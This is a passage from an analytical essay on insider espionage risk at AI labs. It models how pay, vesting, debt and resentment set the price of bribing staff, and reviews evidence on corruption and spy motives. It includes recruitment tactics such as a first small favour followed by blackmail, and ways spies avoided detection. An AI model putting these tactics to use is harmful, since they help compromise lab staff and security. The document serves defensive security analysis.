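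In the logarithmic case, an employee who becomes twenty times richer requires a bribe twenty times as large. In the risk-neutral case with a fixed fear of prison, having twenty times as much forfeitable pay only doubled the bribe. The logarithmic case supports scaling old bribes in proportion to pay, at least if wealth has grown in line with pay. That method put the price of recruiting another Ames at $46 million. The risk-neutral result is much closer to adjusting old bribes for inflation alone.

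With logarithmic utility, the price rises with wealth partly because capture is assumed to take a fixed share of wealth. Suppose instead that capture costs every employee exactly $5 million and has a 30 percent chance of happening. An employee worth $6 million would want a bribe of $6.9 million, because capture would almost ruin them, while one worth $60 million could absorb the loss and would want only $2.3 million. Wealth can therefore make an employee cheaper to bribe when the penalty is a fine or a lost job.

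Prison is different because money does little to reduce the harm. If a sentence would be as bad for the employee as losing nine-tenths of their wealth, the smallest bribe they would accept is again 1.7 times their wealth, even if the court does not take their shares. Rich employees should therefore be expensive to bribe if they fear prison, and may be fairly cheap if they expect the lab to dismiss them quietly.

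Logarithmic utility also assumes that people are averse to risk, but offenders may not be. Becker showed that if a rise in the chance of conviction deters people more than an equal percentage rise in the punishment, those people prefer risk. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States generally found this pattern. The crimes included burglary and car theft, so the studies are weak evidence about AI researchers. But an insider who accepts a bribe is unlikely to be typical of the staff. The price calculated from logarithmic utility may be reasonably accurate for most researchers but far too high for the few who would consider an offer.

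Higher pay also gives no extra protection against people motivated by a cause. If the chance of capture is 30 percent, anyone who values the act slightly more than a doubling of their wealth would do it without a bribe, whether they have $1 million or $60 million.

### Vested shares and lost leverage

Vesting lowers the risk-neutral price because it reduces forfeitable pay. For the long-serving researcher with $60 million in shares, forfeitable pay falls from $18 million to $3 million when the last shares vest. With D at $5 million and a 30 percent chance of being caught, the price falls from $9.9 million to $3.4 million. The logarithmic price may not fall at all if the researcher fears prison or expects a court to take the shares.

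Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had already cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. Before Anthropic's listing, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering unusually long lock-ups, periods when shareholders may not sell. A lock-up on vested shares delays their sale but doesn't put them at risk of forfeiture, so it adds nothing to W.

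A lock-up can also deter theft because an employee who has to hold the shares bears part of any damage the theft does to the company. If news of a leak cut the share price by a tenth, someone holding $45 million in vested shares would lose $4.5 million. At a 30 percent chance of capture, this would raise the smallest bribe they would accept by $6.4 million. The same amount of forfeitable pay would raise it by less, because the employee loses that pay only if caught. But a secret theft might never affect the share price.

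Paying staff too quickly can weaken their reason to stay, as happened at Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo. Google paid the engineers cash when they reached technical milestones, and many early staff had a sixteenfold multiplier on their bonuses, according to *The Dangerous Economics of Walk-Away Wealth in the AI Talent War*, an essay in the newsletter Soft Currency. An engineer with $500,000 in project units could receive $8 million in one year. Several leading engineers left to start competitors, including Anthony Levandowski, who had received about $120 million. Uber bought his new company, and Waymo then sued Uber over trade secrets. The engineers might have left without the bonuses, since investors were eager to fund driverless cars, but unvested pay no longer gave them a reason to stay. Alphabet, Google's parent, later introduced units that it can force former employees to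 sell back, even after vesting.

An employee who has fully vested and is about to resign has no future pay to lose, so W is zero. Shapiro and Stiglitz observed that a worker who expects to leave soon may as well cheat. With D at $5 million, the smallest bribe a risk-neutral employee in this position would accept is $2.1 million at a 30 percent chance of being caught and about $260,000 at 5 percent. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether its newly rich staff would quit.

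Labs could make shares vest more slowly, so that employees always had a large sum at risk, which economists call a bond. Dickens, Katz and colleagues showed in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989) that, in the simplest model, a firm should take a large bond from each worker and spend nothing on monitoring. Real firms do almost the opposite. One survey found that American businesses spent about $12 billion a year on security, much of it to control crime by employees. Dickens and colleagues thought this was most likely because the law restricts penalty clauses in contracts and harsh punishments damage morale. A firm that cannot take a large enough bond has to pay its staff a premium, monitor them or do both.

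An employer may also be tempted to dismiss employees to avoid paying their deferred pay. The games company Activision dismissed the two heads of its Call of Duty studio for insubordination in 2010. They alleged that Activision had looked for grounds to dismiss them before a large bonus fell due, and said it owed them $36 million for a single quarter. The parties settled in 2012. Employees who fear such treatment will value their unvested shares less, so the shares will do less to deter them from taking a bribe. A dispute over the shares could also leave a well-paid employee with a grievance.

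Vesting suits the early months of a job, when a lab knows least about its new staff. Akerlof and Katz found that when workers post no explicit bond, paying them a premium can cost a firm less than accepting misconduct early in the contract. A large grant of unvested shares gives a new recruit something to lose from the start, unless a vesting cliff or a doubtful share price makes the grant seem unlikely to pay out.

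### Misjudged risk, debts and resentment

The formula depends on the employee's own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. If the true chance of capture is 30 percent but the scientist believes it is 5 percent, the scientist will accept $580,000 instead of the $4.7 million they would demand if they knew the true risk. Higher pay does little to offset the mistake, because the scientist also multiplies the extra pay by 5 percent.

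Williams may have made this mistake. He signed his first contract for about $240,000. Suppose his forfeitable pay was $2 million and D was $5 million. If he had no moral objection and no other reason to sell, he must have thought his chance of being caught was about 3 percent or less. That confidence would have been understandable, because he could see the secure network's logs. He may also have counted on further sales, or not done the calculation at all.

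Insiders can also misjudge whether the buyer will pay. Williams received only about a third of what Operation Zero had promised. An employee who expected the same would need an offer three times as large. For the scientist with a 30 percent chance of being caught, that would be about $14 million. A buyer with a reputation for paying could recruit the same employee with a much smaller offer.

Debt lowers the smallest bribe an employee would accept, even if their salary is large. An employee with a $2 million house and $1.9 million of debts has a net wealth of $100,000. With logarithmic utility, their price is about $170,000 at a 30 percent chance of being caught and $13,000 at a 5 percent chance. These estimates are too low if the employee can count on years of high pay, which is also a form of wealth. But future pay does not help an employee who cannot borrow against it and needs money this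 month.

A large award to one employee can also lower the price of those who do not receive it. The essay on walk-away wealth describes how one engineer's nine-figure payout can make colleagues feel that they are no longer in the same struggle. Suppose a lab gives a star researcher an extra $6 million in unvested shares. If the chance of capture is 30 percent, this raises the researcher's price by $2.6 million. If a colleague with the same access resents the award enough to lower their own m by $500,000, the colleague's price falls by about $700,000. The lab may then be easier to penetrate, because a buyer needs to recruit only one of them.

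### After the first favour

A recruiter can pay less than the full price by first asking for something small. Suppose the first request is for an internal staff list, and the scientist sees a 1 percent chance of dismissal and no chance of prison. The scientist's price is then about $61,000, and the technician's is about $3,000.

By the second request, as Ames found, refusing is no longer safe. Let h be the chance that an employee who refuses to continue is exposed, with the same penalties as for capture. The smallest acceptable bribe becomes

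B = [(p − h)(W + D) + m] ÷ (1 − p)

If h is 20 percent and p is 30 percent, the scientist's price for the second act is $1.6 million instead of $4.7 million. The price is zero if h equals p and m is zero. If h rises to 50 percent, the price is −$3.1 million for the scientist and −$1.5 million for the technician. The recruiter no longer has to pay either of them, and the scientist is under more pressure because he or she has more to lose. High pay therefore gives a blackmailer more power over an employee who has already done something wrong, even though it protects one who hasn't.

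A lab can reverse part of this effect by promising that employees who quickly report a first favour will keep their jobs and shares. If the scientist believes the promise and does not fear prosecution, refusing the second request is safe again, and the smallest bribe the scientist would accept for it returns to $4.7 million.

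## Whether higher pay has reduced bribe-taking in practice

Higher pay has reduced bribe-taking in some places, mainly where officials expected to be caught. In Hong Kong, a 10 percent pay rise was associated with 10 to 18 percent fewer corruption convictions. Ghana doubled police pay without tightening enforcement, and the bribes officers took from truck drivers grew by about a quarter. Some rich executives and consultants have also sold or misused confidential information, sometimes for sums that were tiny compared with their wealth.

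These studies test different claims, and the same evidence can support one and count against another. One claim is that higher pay reduces the number of people who take bribes. Another is that it raises the sum they demand, as the formula for the smallest acceptable bribe predicts. A third is that it has these effects only when there is a real chance of getting caught.

### Comparisons between countries

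The best-known study, Van Rijckeghem and Weder di Mauro's *Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation* (2001), compared civil service wages with perceptions of corruption in 31 countries between 1982 and 1994. An earlier version, *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), reported that developing countries with better-paid officials had less corruption.

Pay matters a great deal if officials take bribes only until they reach an income they consider fair, but much less if they weigh a bribe against the risk of losing their job, because the bribes on offer are so much larger than their wages. The data could not show which explanation was right.

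Later researchers disagree about what the study found. *Effects of Public Sector Wages on Corruption* (Demirguc-Kunt, Lokshin and Kolchin, 2023) counts it among the studies that link higher wages to less corruption, while *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) lists it among those that found no significant effect.

A deeper problem with such comparisons is that corruption can cause low pay. A corrupt government may have little money for salaries, or may keep them low on purpose. Bris and colleagues cite an account of Indonesia under Soeharto in which low salaries made public employees depend on corrupt income, and therefore on the regime.

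Need may also explain some of the link. *Money matters*, a later study of public sector wages, considers the possibility that officials take bribes because they cannot live on their wages. If so, raises should reduce bribe-taking until wages cover basic needs. Evidence of that effect would not apply to a software engineer on $1 million a year.

### Audits in Buenos Aires

A crackdown in Argentina gave researchers a better test because monitoring changed during the study. Each of the 33 public hospitals in Buenos Aires bought its own supplies, according to *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* (2000). A hospital that paid far more than the others for the same basic product was therefore either careless or corrupt.

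Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, tracked these prices in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months of the crackdown. They later rose, but stayed 10 percent below their original level.

Higher wages made no difference in the first phase, when officials could expect the most intense auditing. In the later phase, when auditing was moderate, higher wages were associated with lower prices. This roughly fits the theory of dismissal, in which pay matters at intermediate levels of auditing, because even a well-paid official risks nothing by stealing if nobody checks, and even badly paid officials behave if they all expect to be caught.

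Prices are an indirect measure of bribe-taking, though. Bris and colleagues point out that officials who know they are being observed may follow the rules more closely, even if they were honest before. U4's *Pay for honesty*, a policy brief that draws on the hospital research, advises raising low wages together with improving audits and prosecution. It warns that raising pay is unlikely to work where officials generally go unpunished.

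### Double pay for Ghana's police

In July 2010, Ghana's government doubled police salaries, partly to stop officers from taking bribes on the roads, and left other officials' pay unchanged. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, used records that truck drivers kept between 2006 and 2012 on the route from the port of Tema to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The drivers wrote down each delay and payment on 2,147 trips, which included more than 47,000 stops. Their papers were in order, so officers had no obvious reason to ask for money.

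The comparison groups were Ghanaian customs officers and officials in Burkina Faso, none of whom got the raise. Relative to Ghana's customs officers, the police:

- spent 1.6 minutes longer seeking a bribe at each stop, an increase of 19 percent
- took 25 to 28 percent more at each stop, or about 25 cents
- stopped each truck 0.7 more times per trip, an increase of 8 percent

The share of police stops that ended without a bribe also rose, from 10 percent to 19 percent. But because officers made more stops, the number of bribes per trip did not change, and drivers paid more in total.

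Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed what officers believed they ought to earn. They credit the idea to Kofi, an Accra taxi driver, who told them the raise had made policemen "more important" people who needed the income of important people.

The increase in bribes is less certain than the increase in effort. Police and customs bribes had followed different trends in some earlier years, and customs officers took smaller bribes after July 2010, which explains part of the gap. In a comparison of the same trucks after they crossed into Burkina Faso, police bribes had still risen by about a third. Even on a sceptical reading, doubling police pay did not reduce the bribes they took.

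### Forty-six years in Hong Kong

The strongest evidence that higher pay can reduce corruption comes from Bris and colleagues. They followed 90 government departments and public bodies in Hong Kong from 1974 to 2019, a period with 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions of officials for corruption. All the departments were subject to the same courts and anti-corruption commission, so comparing them avoids many of the problems of comparing countries. Bris and colleagues also adjusted for differences in the opportunity for corruption, using the number of times the commission had studied each department's procedures for weaknesses.

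A 10 percent rise in a department's average salary was associated with 2 percent fewer prosecutions, 10 to 18 percent fewer convictions and 4 to 5 percent less bribe money in total. Because prosecutions barely fell, most of the drop in convictions must have come from cases that prosecutors brought and lost, which is hard to explain by greater honesty.

The results also conflict with part of the researchers' model, which predicts that better-paid officials take fewer bribes but demand more for each. Officials in better-paid departments took smaller bribes, whether measured per case or per offender, while Ghana's police took larger bribes when they were better paid.

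Hong Kong punished corruption severely. From 1971, officials committed a crime if they had more wealth than their salary could explain, and they had to prove their innocence. The case of Peter Godber, a well-paid deputy police commander, led to the new commission. Investigators found bank deposits worth five times everything he had earned in 20 years in the colony. He used his police pass to get around immigration checks and fled to London.

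Higher pay was no longer linked to honesty in Hong Kong in the years around its return to China in 1997. The public expected enforcement to weaken, although it did not, and the commission increased its investigators from about four per 1,000 civil servants to six. The share of people who thought the commission's work was effective fell by almost 20 percentage points between 1993 and 2000. Bris and colleagues conclude that pay deters corruption only while officials believe they will be punished. This is one episode, and other things changed in those years, but it fits the theory.

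| Study | What changed | Fewer bribes? | Larger bribes? | Depends on monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Rijckeghem and Weder di Mauro | wages differed between 31 countries | less perceived corruption, though later researchers dispute it | not tested | not tested |
| Di Tella and Schargrodsky | audits tightened, then eased | lower prices where pay was higher, in the later phase | not tested | yes |
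| Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang | police pay doubled | no change per trip | yes, by 25 to 28 percent | not tested, as enforcement stayed the same |
| Bris and colleagues | pay varied between 90 departments | yes | no, smaller | yes, judging by the years around 1997 |

Other research is just as divided. Of the 11 single-country studies that Bris and colleagues list, five found less corruption where pay was higher, two found more, two found no effect and two had mixed results. In three of five experiments, higher pay reduced bribe-taking. The largest of these, in Burkina Faso, had only 247 participants.

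### People who were already rich

None of these officials earned nearly as much as an AI researcher. Insider trading, the illegal use of confidential information to buy or sell shares, offers better evidence about high earners. It resembles the sale of an algorithmic insight, because the information may be a single sentence and whoever passes it on usually risks a career.

Two studies of executives reached opposite conclusions. *Do an Insider's Wealth and Income Matter in the Decision to Engage* (Kallunki, 2018) examines company insiders in Sweden, using data on each person's wealth and income. In the month after less wealthy insiders sold shares in their own companies, the price fell by an average of 1.7 percent relative to the market. It did not fall significantly after sales by wealthier insiders. The less wealthy insiders therefore seem to have made more use of what they knew. But both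 groups were equally good at buying before a rise, which is less likely to damage a reputation than selling before a fall.

Bhattacharya and Marshall (2011), in *Do They Do It for the Money?*, studied top American executives indicted for illegal trades made between 1989 and 2002. They found that indictments were concentrated among the richer executives, even after they allowed for company size and the profit available. Bhattacharya and Marshall had expected to find mostly the less well paid, who had less to lose. They mention the civil case against the businesswoman Martha Stewart, who allegedly avoided a loss of $45,673, or 0.007 percent of her net worth.

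The two studies measured different behaviour. The Swedish insiders reported their trades openly and ran little risk of prosecution, while the Americans were accused of crimes. People who commit a crime for a sum they would hardly notice may not be making the calculation that higher pay is supposed to change. Bhattacharya and Marshall suggest hubris or company culture as motives, but they could not test either with their data.

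Most insiders make little from their position. Cziraki and Gider (2021), in *The Dollar Profits to Insider Trading*, put the median insider's profit at $464 a year. The danger comes from a small minority, and monitoring seems to affect them too. *Executives' Legal Records and Insider Trading Activities* (2016) compared senior executives at the same firms and found that those with a record of breaking the law made more profitable trades. Their profits were significantly lower where governance was stronger.

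Some evidence suggests that high earners respond to changes in their income. According to Knowledge at Wharton, executives recovered 12 to 16 cents of every extra dollar of income tax through insider trading profits. If the effect also worked in reverse, each extra dollar of after-tax pay would prevent 12 to 16 cents of such profits.

Ahern (2017), in *Information networks*, gives the most detailed picture of the people involved in insider trading. He read the legal documents for American cases filed between 2009 and 2013, which named 622 people in 183 networks. Top executives were the largest group, at 107 people (17 percent). The median trader made about $72,000 per tip. Ahern used house values as a rough guide to wealth, and the median was $656,000, which suggests they were comfortable rather than extremely rich.

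Executives may head the list only because they hear more secrets, and Ahern thinks his sample contains too many wealthy traders because regulators are more likely to notice large trades. Most of the documents are also accusations. Still, they show that a high position did not stop these people from sharing secrets, and that money was often only part of the arrangement. More than a third of the 622 did not trade, though some may have been paid in other ways. Of the 461 pairs who shared tips, 23 percent were relatives and 35 percent were friends. Tips tended to pass from junior people to senior ones, perhaps to win favour.

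### Half a million dollars a year for a McKinsey partner

Ahern uses the network around Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund firm Galleon, to illustrate how tips spread. One of Rajaratnam's sources was Anil Kumar, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, whom he had known since business school. In 2003 Rajaratnam offered Kumar up to $500,000 a year for information about McKinsey's clients, according to *Former McKinsey Director Pleads Guilty in Manhattan Federal Court to Insider Trading* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2010).

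Kumar later testified that he had to speak to Rajaratnam only once every four to six weeks, or roughly $40,000 to $60,000 a conversation. He refused at first because private consulting broke his agreement with McKinsey. Rajaratnam won him over with "You're underpaid. ... You deserve more," Courthouse News reported from the trial. Nothing in this account suggests that Rajaratnam had to raise the offer. Kumar, a successful consultant, accepted it once he could think of the money as something he was owed, much as Kofi said of Ghana's policemen.

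The money went through a Swiss account and into Galleon's funds under the name of Kumar's housekeeper. Kumar testified that Rajaratnam kept pressing him for more detail, and that he felt obliged to help because the payments kept coming. In 2006 Kumar told Rajaratnam that the chip company AMD was negotiating to buy ATI. Galleon made about $19.2 million on ATI's shares, and Rajaratnam sent Kumar a $1 million "bonus".

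Rajaratnam paid Kumar a total of $1.75 million to $2 million, about a tenth of the $19.7 million or more that Galleon made from his tips. The payments he reinvested grew to about $2.6 million. The chief prosecutor described the affair as a scheme for people who were already wealthy to get richer quickly.

Kumar pleaded guilty in 2010 and helped to convict Rajaratnam. He received two years' probation, forfeited $2.26 million and paid a $25,000 fine, according to the same office's *Former McKinsey Senior Partner Anil Kumar Sentenced In Manhattan Federal Court* (2012). The forfeiture and fine took most of what he had made, but his main loss was his career. High pay is meant to deter bribe-taking by giving people more to lose if their careers end. It did not deter Kumar in 2003, perhaps because he did not expect to be caught.

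### From traffic police to engineers

The studies of officials are hard to apply to an AI lab, partly because the differences in pay are so large. Anthropic's average pay is about 6.9 times Ames's salary in today's money. If the Hong Kong estimates held over such a difference, paying staff 6.9 times as much would reduce:

- prosecutions by about 34 percent
- total bribe money by 54 to 64 percent
- convictions by 88 to 98 percent

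The results vary too much, from 34 to 98 percent, to justify basing a security policy on them.

Ghana's police pay rise can be used to roughly estimate e, the number used earlier to describe how strongly bribes rise with pay. Police salaries doubled, and bribes rose by between 25 percent and about a third, which makes e roughly 0.3 to 0.4. On that basis, recruiting another Ames would cost $12 million to $15 million, much closer to the earlier low estimate of $6.7 million than to the high one of $46 million. But e may be different for espionage, because the Ghanaian bribes were worth only about a dollar each and officers who asked drivers for slightly more did not risk prison for spying.

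In the model that Bris and colleagues use, higher pay reduces the number of bribes by making them too expensive for some buyers. An official who would lose $10,000 if dismissed, and who sees a 10 percent chance of getting caught, asks for about $1,100 to issue a permit. If dismissal would cost the official $20,000, the price rises to about $2,200. An applicant whose permit is worth $1,500 then gives up, while one whose permit is worth $10,000 still pays. High salaries at a lab should deter a small criminal group before they deter a state that values the model weights at tens of millions of dollars.

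Serious betrayals are also too rare for a lab to tell from its own record whether higher pay has reduced them. If a lab would otherwise suffer one every ten years, a 15 percent reduction would mean one about every twelve years, and a single theft could still do most of the damage.

When India raised the wage in its public employment scheme, officials who stole from the scheme could expect to steal more in future. *Corruption Dynamics* (Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2012) estimated that their wish to protect this future income reduced the total effect of the wage rise on theft by about 64 percent. Similarly, an engineer who sells secrets every month may take less each time to avoid getting caught. That would limit each loss but could also keep the engineer undetected for longer.

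The finding that pay works best alongside monitoring is the most likely to apply to engineers, since it appears in both Buenos Aires and Hong Kong, and executives' trading profits also fell under stronger governance. But labs cannot catch people the way Hong Kong did. Its commission relied heavily on the public, who made 41,540 complaints about officials over the period. Someone who has to bribe an official for a permit has a reason to complain, but when an engineer sells a training method, both the engineer and the buyer want to keep the sale quiet. The lab therefore has to notice the theft itself or hear about it from one of the engineer's colleagues.

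## Spies moved by ideology, grievance, coercion or deception

Money is the most common motive among Americans caught spying, but many acted mainly for other reasons, and some would have been insulted by an offer of money. Of the 67 Americans who began espionage-related offences between 1990 and 2015, Herbig classes 42 as acting mainly for something other than money. She records no financial motive for 30 of the 67. Higher pay gives an employer little protection against people who spy for other reasons.

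### Motives in 209 American cases

Herbig's coders worked from press reports, court papers and other public sources, and did not interview the offenders. They recorded a lone motive as the sole motive and ranked multiple motives as primary, secondary or tertiary. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime, because spies tend to give flattering accounts of their motives after arrest, but in some cases they had only the later account. Herbig accepts that the ranking is subjective.

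"Divided loyalties" covers anyone who put another country or a cause ahead of the United States. Disgruntlement is resentment or disappointment, usually over treatment at work, and ingratiation is the wish to win another person's favour. The first number in the table is how many people had the motive as their only or primary one, and the second is how many had it to any degree.

| Motive | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
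|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 / 41 | 47 / 58 | 25 / 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 / 17 | 13 / 18 | 24 / 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 / 17 | 5 / 22 | 10 / 20 |
| Ingratiation | 5 / 6 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 22 |
| Coercion | 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
| Thrills | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 | 0 / 5 |
| Recognition | 0 / 2 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 18 |

Only 53 of the 209 spied for money alone, including 7 of the most recent group. In Herbig's data, money made up 45 percent of all recorded motives in the 1980s and 28 percent since 1990. Many people had several motives, so the share of people who wanted money was much higher, at 60 percent before 1980, 78 percent in the 1980s and 55 percent since 1990.

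If labs faced the same mix of offenders as the US government has since 1990, pay high enough to stop everyone who acted mainly for money would prevent only 37 percent of offences. Even stopping everyone with any financial motive would prevent only 55 percent.

The mix of motives at an AI lab could easily be different. Part of the recent rise in divided loyalties comes from the wider range of offences now counted as espionage. Motives also differ between military and civilian spies. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study of 150 cases from the same research centre, found that among spies who gave a single motive, three-quarters of those in the military named money, compared with a quarter of the civilians. AI staff are civilians, so money may be less important among them than the overall figures suggest.

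Ingratiation has become much more common as a secondary motive. Some offenders were helping a husband, a lover or a parent. Nathaniel Nicholson, for example, worked for his father, a former CIA officer in prison for spying for Russia. Herbig notes how often offenders described betrayal as helping someone. The number who wanted recognition, such as a better job or more influence, also rose, from 2 to 18. A large salary might satisfy some of them, since it is a form of recognition.

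### Montes, Fuchs, Hall and Philby

Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years and took no money except for some expenses. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005). She was also studying for a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University. She was angry about American policy in Central America, and someone at the university noticed her passionate views about Cuba. She soon met Cuban recruiters, CNN (2016) reported. The FBI believes she was already working for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985.

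She became one of the agency's leading analysts on Cuba and gave the Cubans the names of four American undercover officers. She told the court she had felt "morally obligated to help the island defend itself". Peter Lapp, the FBI agent who arrested her, told OnCuba News she had said that payment from the Cubans would have offended her. Offering her money could therefore have made her less willing to help.

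Montes was also hard to catch. She memorised documents at work instead of taking them home, then typed out the details on her own laptop in the evening. A lab employee could pass on a short algorithmic insight in the same way. She also had no unexplained wealth, which 21 percent of Herbig's offenders displayed. A counterintelligence officer questioned her in 1996 after she left a crisis meeting early. He felt she was hiding something but had nothing to pursue. The FBI arrested her five years later, after matching her to a computer purchase it knew the unidentified spy had made, and she received a 25-year sentence.

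Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall separately gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb while working at Los Alamos, the American wartime nuclear weapons laboratory. Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. His courier, Harry Gold, said he offered Fuchs $1,500 in early 1945, but Fuchs refused it. Fuchs later accepted £100 from a Soviet contact in Britain and called it a symbolic payment. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

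Hall was a 19-year-old physicist when he approached the Soviets in 1944. There is no evidence that they paid him. In the 1990s he explained that he had feared what might happen if only the United States had atomic weapons. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, largely because the evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that the government wanted to keep secret. A scientist with no lasting loyalty to the Soviet Union could have reached the same conclusion as Hall if he thought any monopoly on the bomb was dangerous.

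Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, a year after he left Cambridge, when he had no secrets to sell. His recruiter, Arnold Deutsch, told him to give up his communist friends and pursue a career that would bring him close to the British government. Philby joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940, and within a few years he was running its section for countering Soviet intelligence. MI6 forced him out in 1951. The Soviets helped him with money when he was out of work, but by then he had served them for almost two decades. He fled to Moscow in 1963.

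RAND gives Philby as an example of candidate placement, in which a state recruits people and then helps them get sensitive jobs. This is slow and expensive, but it can provide very reliable access. An employer's pay cannot deter people who agreed to spy before they were hired. Herbig and Wiskoff found that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to spy, so cases like Philby's and Montes's are rare. They are also among the most damaging, partly because both spied for so long.

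### What Hanssen wanted

RAND notes that Robert Hanssen claimed to have spied purely for money, but people who knew him suspected other motives. He took about $600,000 from Moscow, so money did matter to him. Herbig adds that he enjoyed beating the system and became emotionally attached to his handlers. In March 2000, when they had failed to reply, he wrote that he hated silence and that it had been "a long and lonely time". The letter may be sincere, or he may have been trying to restart the meetings and payments.

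The psychiatrist David Charney interviewed Hanssen and two other spies who had wanted money, and concluded that the underlying motive was usually an unbearable sense of failure. Aldrich Ames similarly said that the $50,000 he first requested from the KGB mattered less for what it could buy than for showing that he was not a failure. These explanations came after the arrests, when spies have a reason to make their motives sound deeper than greed. If they are right, a raise would have prevented the spying only if it had made the man feel successful.

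Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, sold secrets to a man working for China. He denied doing it for money and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. Herbig nevertheless puts money first among his motives, ahead of his friendship with the buyer and the career he hoped the buyer would give him.

Hanssen said he spied for money, but his acquaintances thought that explanation incomplete. Bergersen denied a financial motive, though one seems obvious from the evidence. A lab needs to know whether such a person would still have spied if paid twice the salary, and it cannot learn that from a motive label. Even when researchers correctly code money as the main motive, the person may have wanted it to pay a debt, to impress other people or to settle a score with an employer.

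### Crises and resentment before betrayal

Herbig describes a common pattern in which personal trouble builds over months until some further event makes spying seem like a way out. Her example is someone going through a divorce who is barely coping when another bill arrives from the lawyer.

Of her 209 offenders, at least 68 had trouble with debt. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had begun an affair and 19 had separated from a partner or divorced. An immediate financial crisis appears to have triggered the offence in 16 cases, and a conflict at work or with another person in another 16. The true numbers are probably higher, because public sources often leave out such details. Herbig and Wiskoff found that a quarter of the spies in their study had a personal crisis in the months before they began spying.

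A team at Carnegie Mellon University compared espionage with the sabotage of computer systems by insiders. According to Herbig, the study found that stressful events, including punishment by the employer, made both more likely. How people reacted depended on their temperament and history, and some had already broken rules without the organisation noticing or acting. Other researchers also count happy events, such as a marriage, a promotion or a new job, as sources of stress.

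High pay can prevent some of these crises, since an engineer who earns $1 million a year should find it easier to pay a lawyer or a relative's medical bills. But it does not prevent divorce, bereavement or a humiliating argument with a manager. A high salary may also make a demotion harder to bear for someone who has taken on a large mortgage or come to see the salary as a measure of their worth.

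Disgruntlement was a motive for 59 of the 209 offenders Herbig studied, but the main motive for only 27. It usually accompanied another motive, such as a wish for money. A resentful employee with a good salary might do nothing for years, then act when a recruiter appears or when the company cancels a project. Herbig and Wiskoff's study also covered volunteers, who offered to spy without being recruited. Of the volunteers who gave a single motive, nearly a fifth named disgruntlement with their workplace.

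It would be a mistake to treat every unhappy employee as a suspect. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 percent of known spies had shown at least one warning sign listed in the government's rules for security clearances. They concluded that the signs still could not predict espionage, because so many loyal people show them too. A simple example illustrates the problem. Suppose that one person in a lab of 5,000 will betray it this year, that 500 of the staff are in a personal crisis, and that a crisis makes betrayal five times as likely. The chance that the culprit is among the 500 is

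(500 × 5) ÷ (500 × 5 + 4,500) ≈ 36 percent

The lab would have to investigate 500 people for about a one-in-three chance of including the right one, and would upset many of the others. Offering all 500 leave, counselling or a fair hearing for their complaints would probably do more good.

Screening at the time of hiring has a similar weakness, because most spies decide to spy only after they are hired. At least six Americans were already spying when they were screened again, and they kept their security clearances. Herbig and Wiskoff therefore recommend paying more attention to experienced staff. Colleagues are often the first to notice a change in someone's behaviour, but many are reluctant to report it.

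### Convictions that a recruiter could use

RAND's examples include the beliefs that a lab should be more open and that AI progress should slow. Each belief makes some acts more attractive and others less so. An employee who thinks powerful models should be open to everyone might be tempted to publish the weights, but would gain nothing by secretly giving them to one government. Someone who wants AI progress to slow has a strong reason not to give a rival an algorithmic insight, because it would help the rival catch up and could intensify the race, but might be willing to give a journalist evidence that the company had ignored a danger. In the formula for the smallest acceptable bribe, the moral cost can therefore be negative for one act and very large for another.

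People who work on AI could share Hall's fear of a monopoly. A researcher might believe that no single company or country should control the most capable models, and see a second owner as a safeguard. Unlike a belief in openness or slower progress, this belief could justify a secret transfer to a rival state even to a researcher who knew who the buyer was.

Loyalty to a country can protect a lab as well as endanger it. An American engineer may refuse any sum from a foreign service out of patriotism, just as Adolf Tolkachev, who spied for the CIA, said he would never have gone to the Chinese. Another employee may feel that their own country deserves access to a technology that a few American companies control. Many people who are loyal to two countries see no conflict between those loyalties. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army research centre, gave Israel classified documents between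 1979 and 1985 and took no money. He told the judge he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States.

None of these beliefs is a reason to distrust someone. People can argue at work, in public and before legislators for open models or slower progress, and a lab that tried to exclude everyone who did so would lose many honest employees. It would also lead others to hide their views, and a recruiter could then be the only person who seemed willing to listen. Ana Colon, a college friend of Montes, pointed out that Montes could have opposed American policy through lawful organisations.

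### Whistleblowers and secret sources

A whistleblower and a secret source may have the same complaint about an employer, but the whistleblower takes evidence of suspected wrongdoing to a regulator, a court or the public, hoping someone will act on it. A secret source gives a foreign power or a rival something it can use, and normally wants nobody else to find out. The whistleblower needs to reveal only enough to support the allegation. A document showing that managers ignored a failed safety test could be enough, and a copy of the model weights would add nothing to it.

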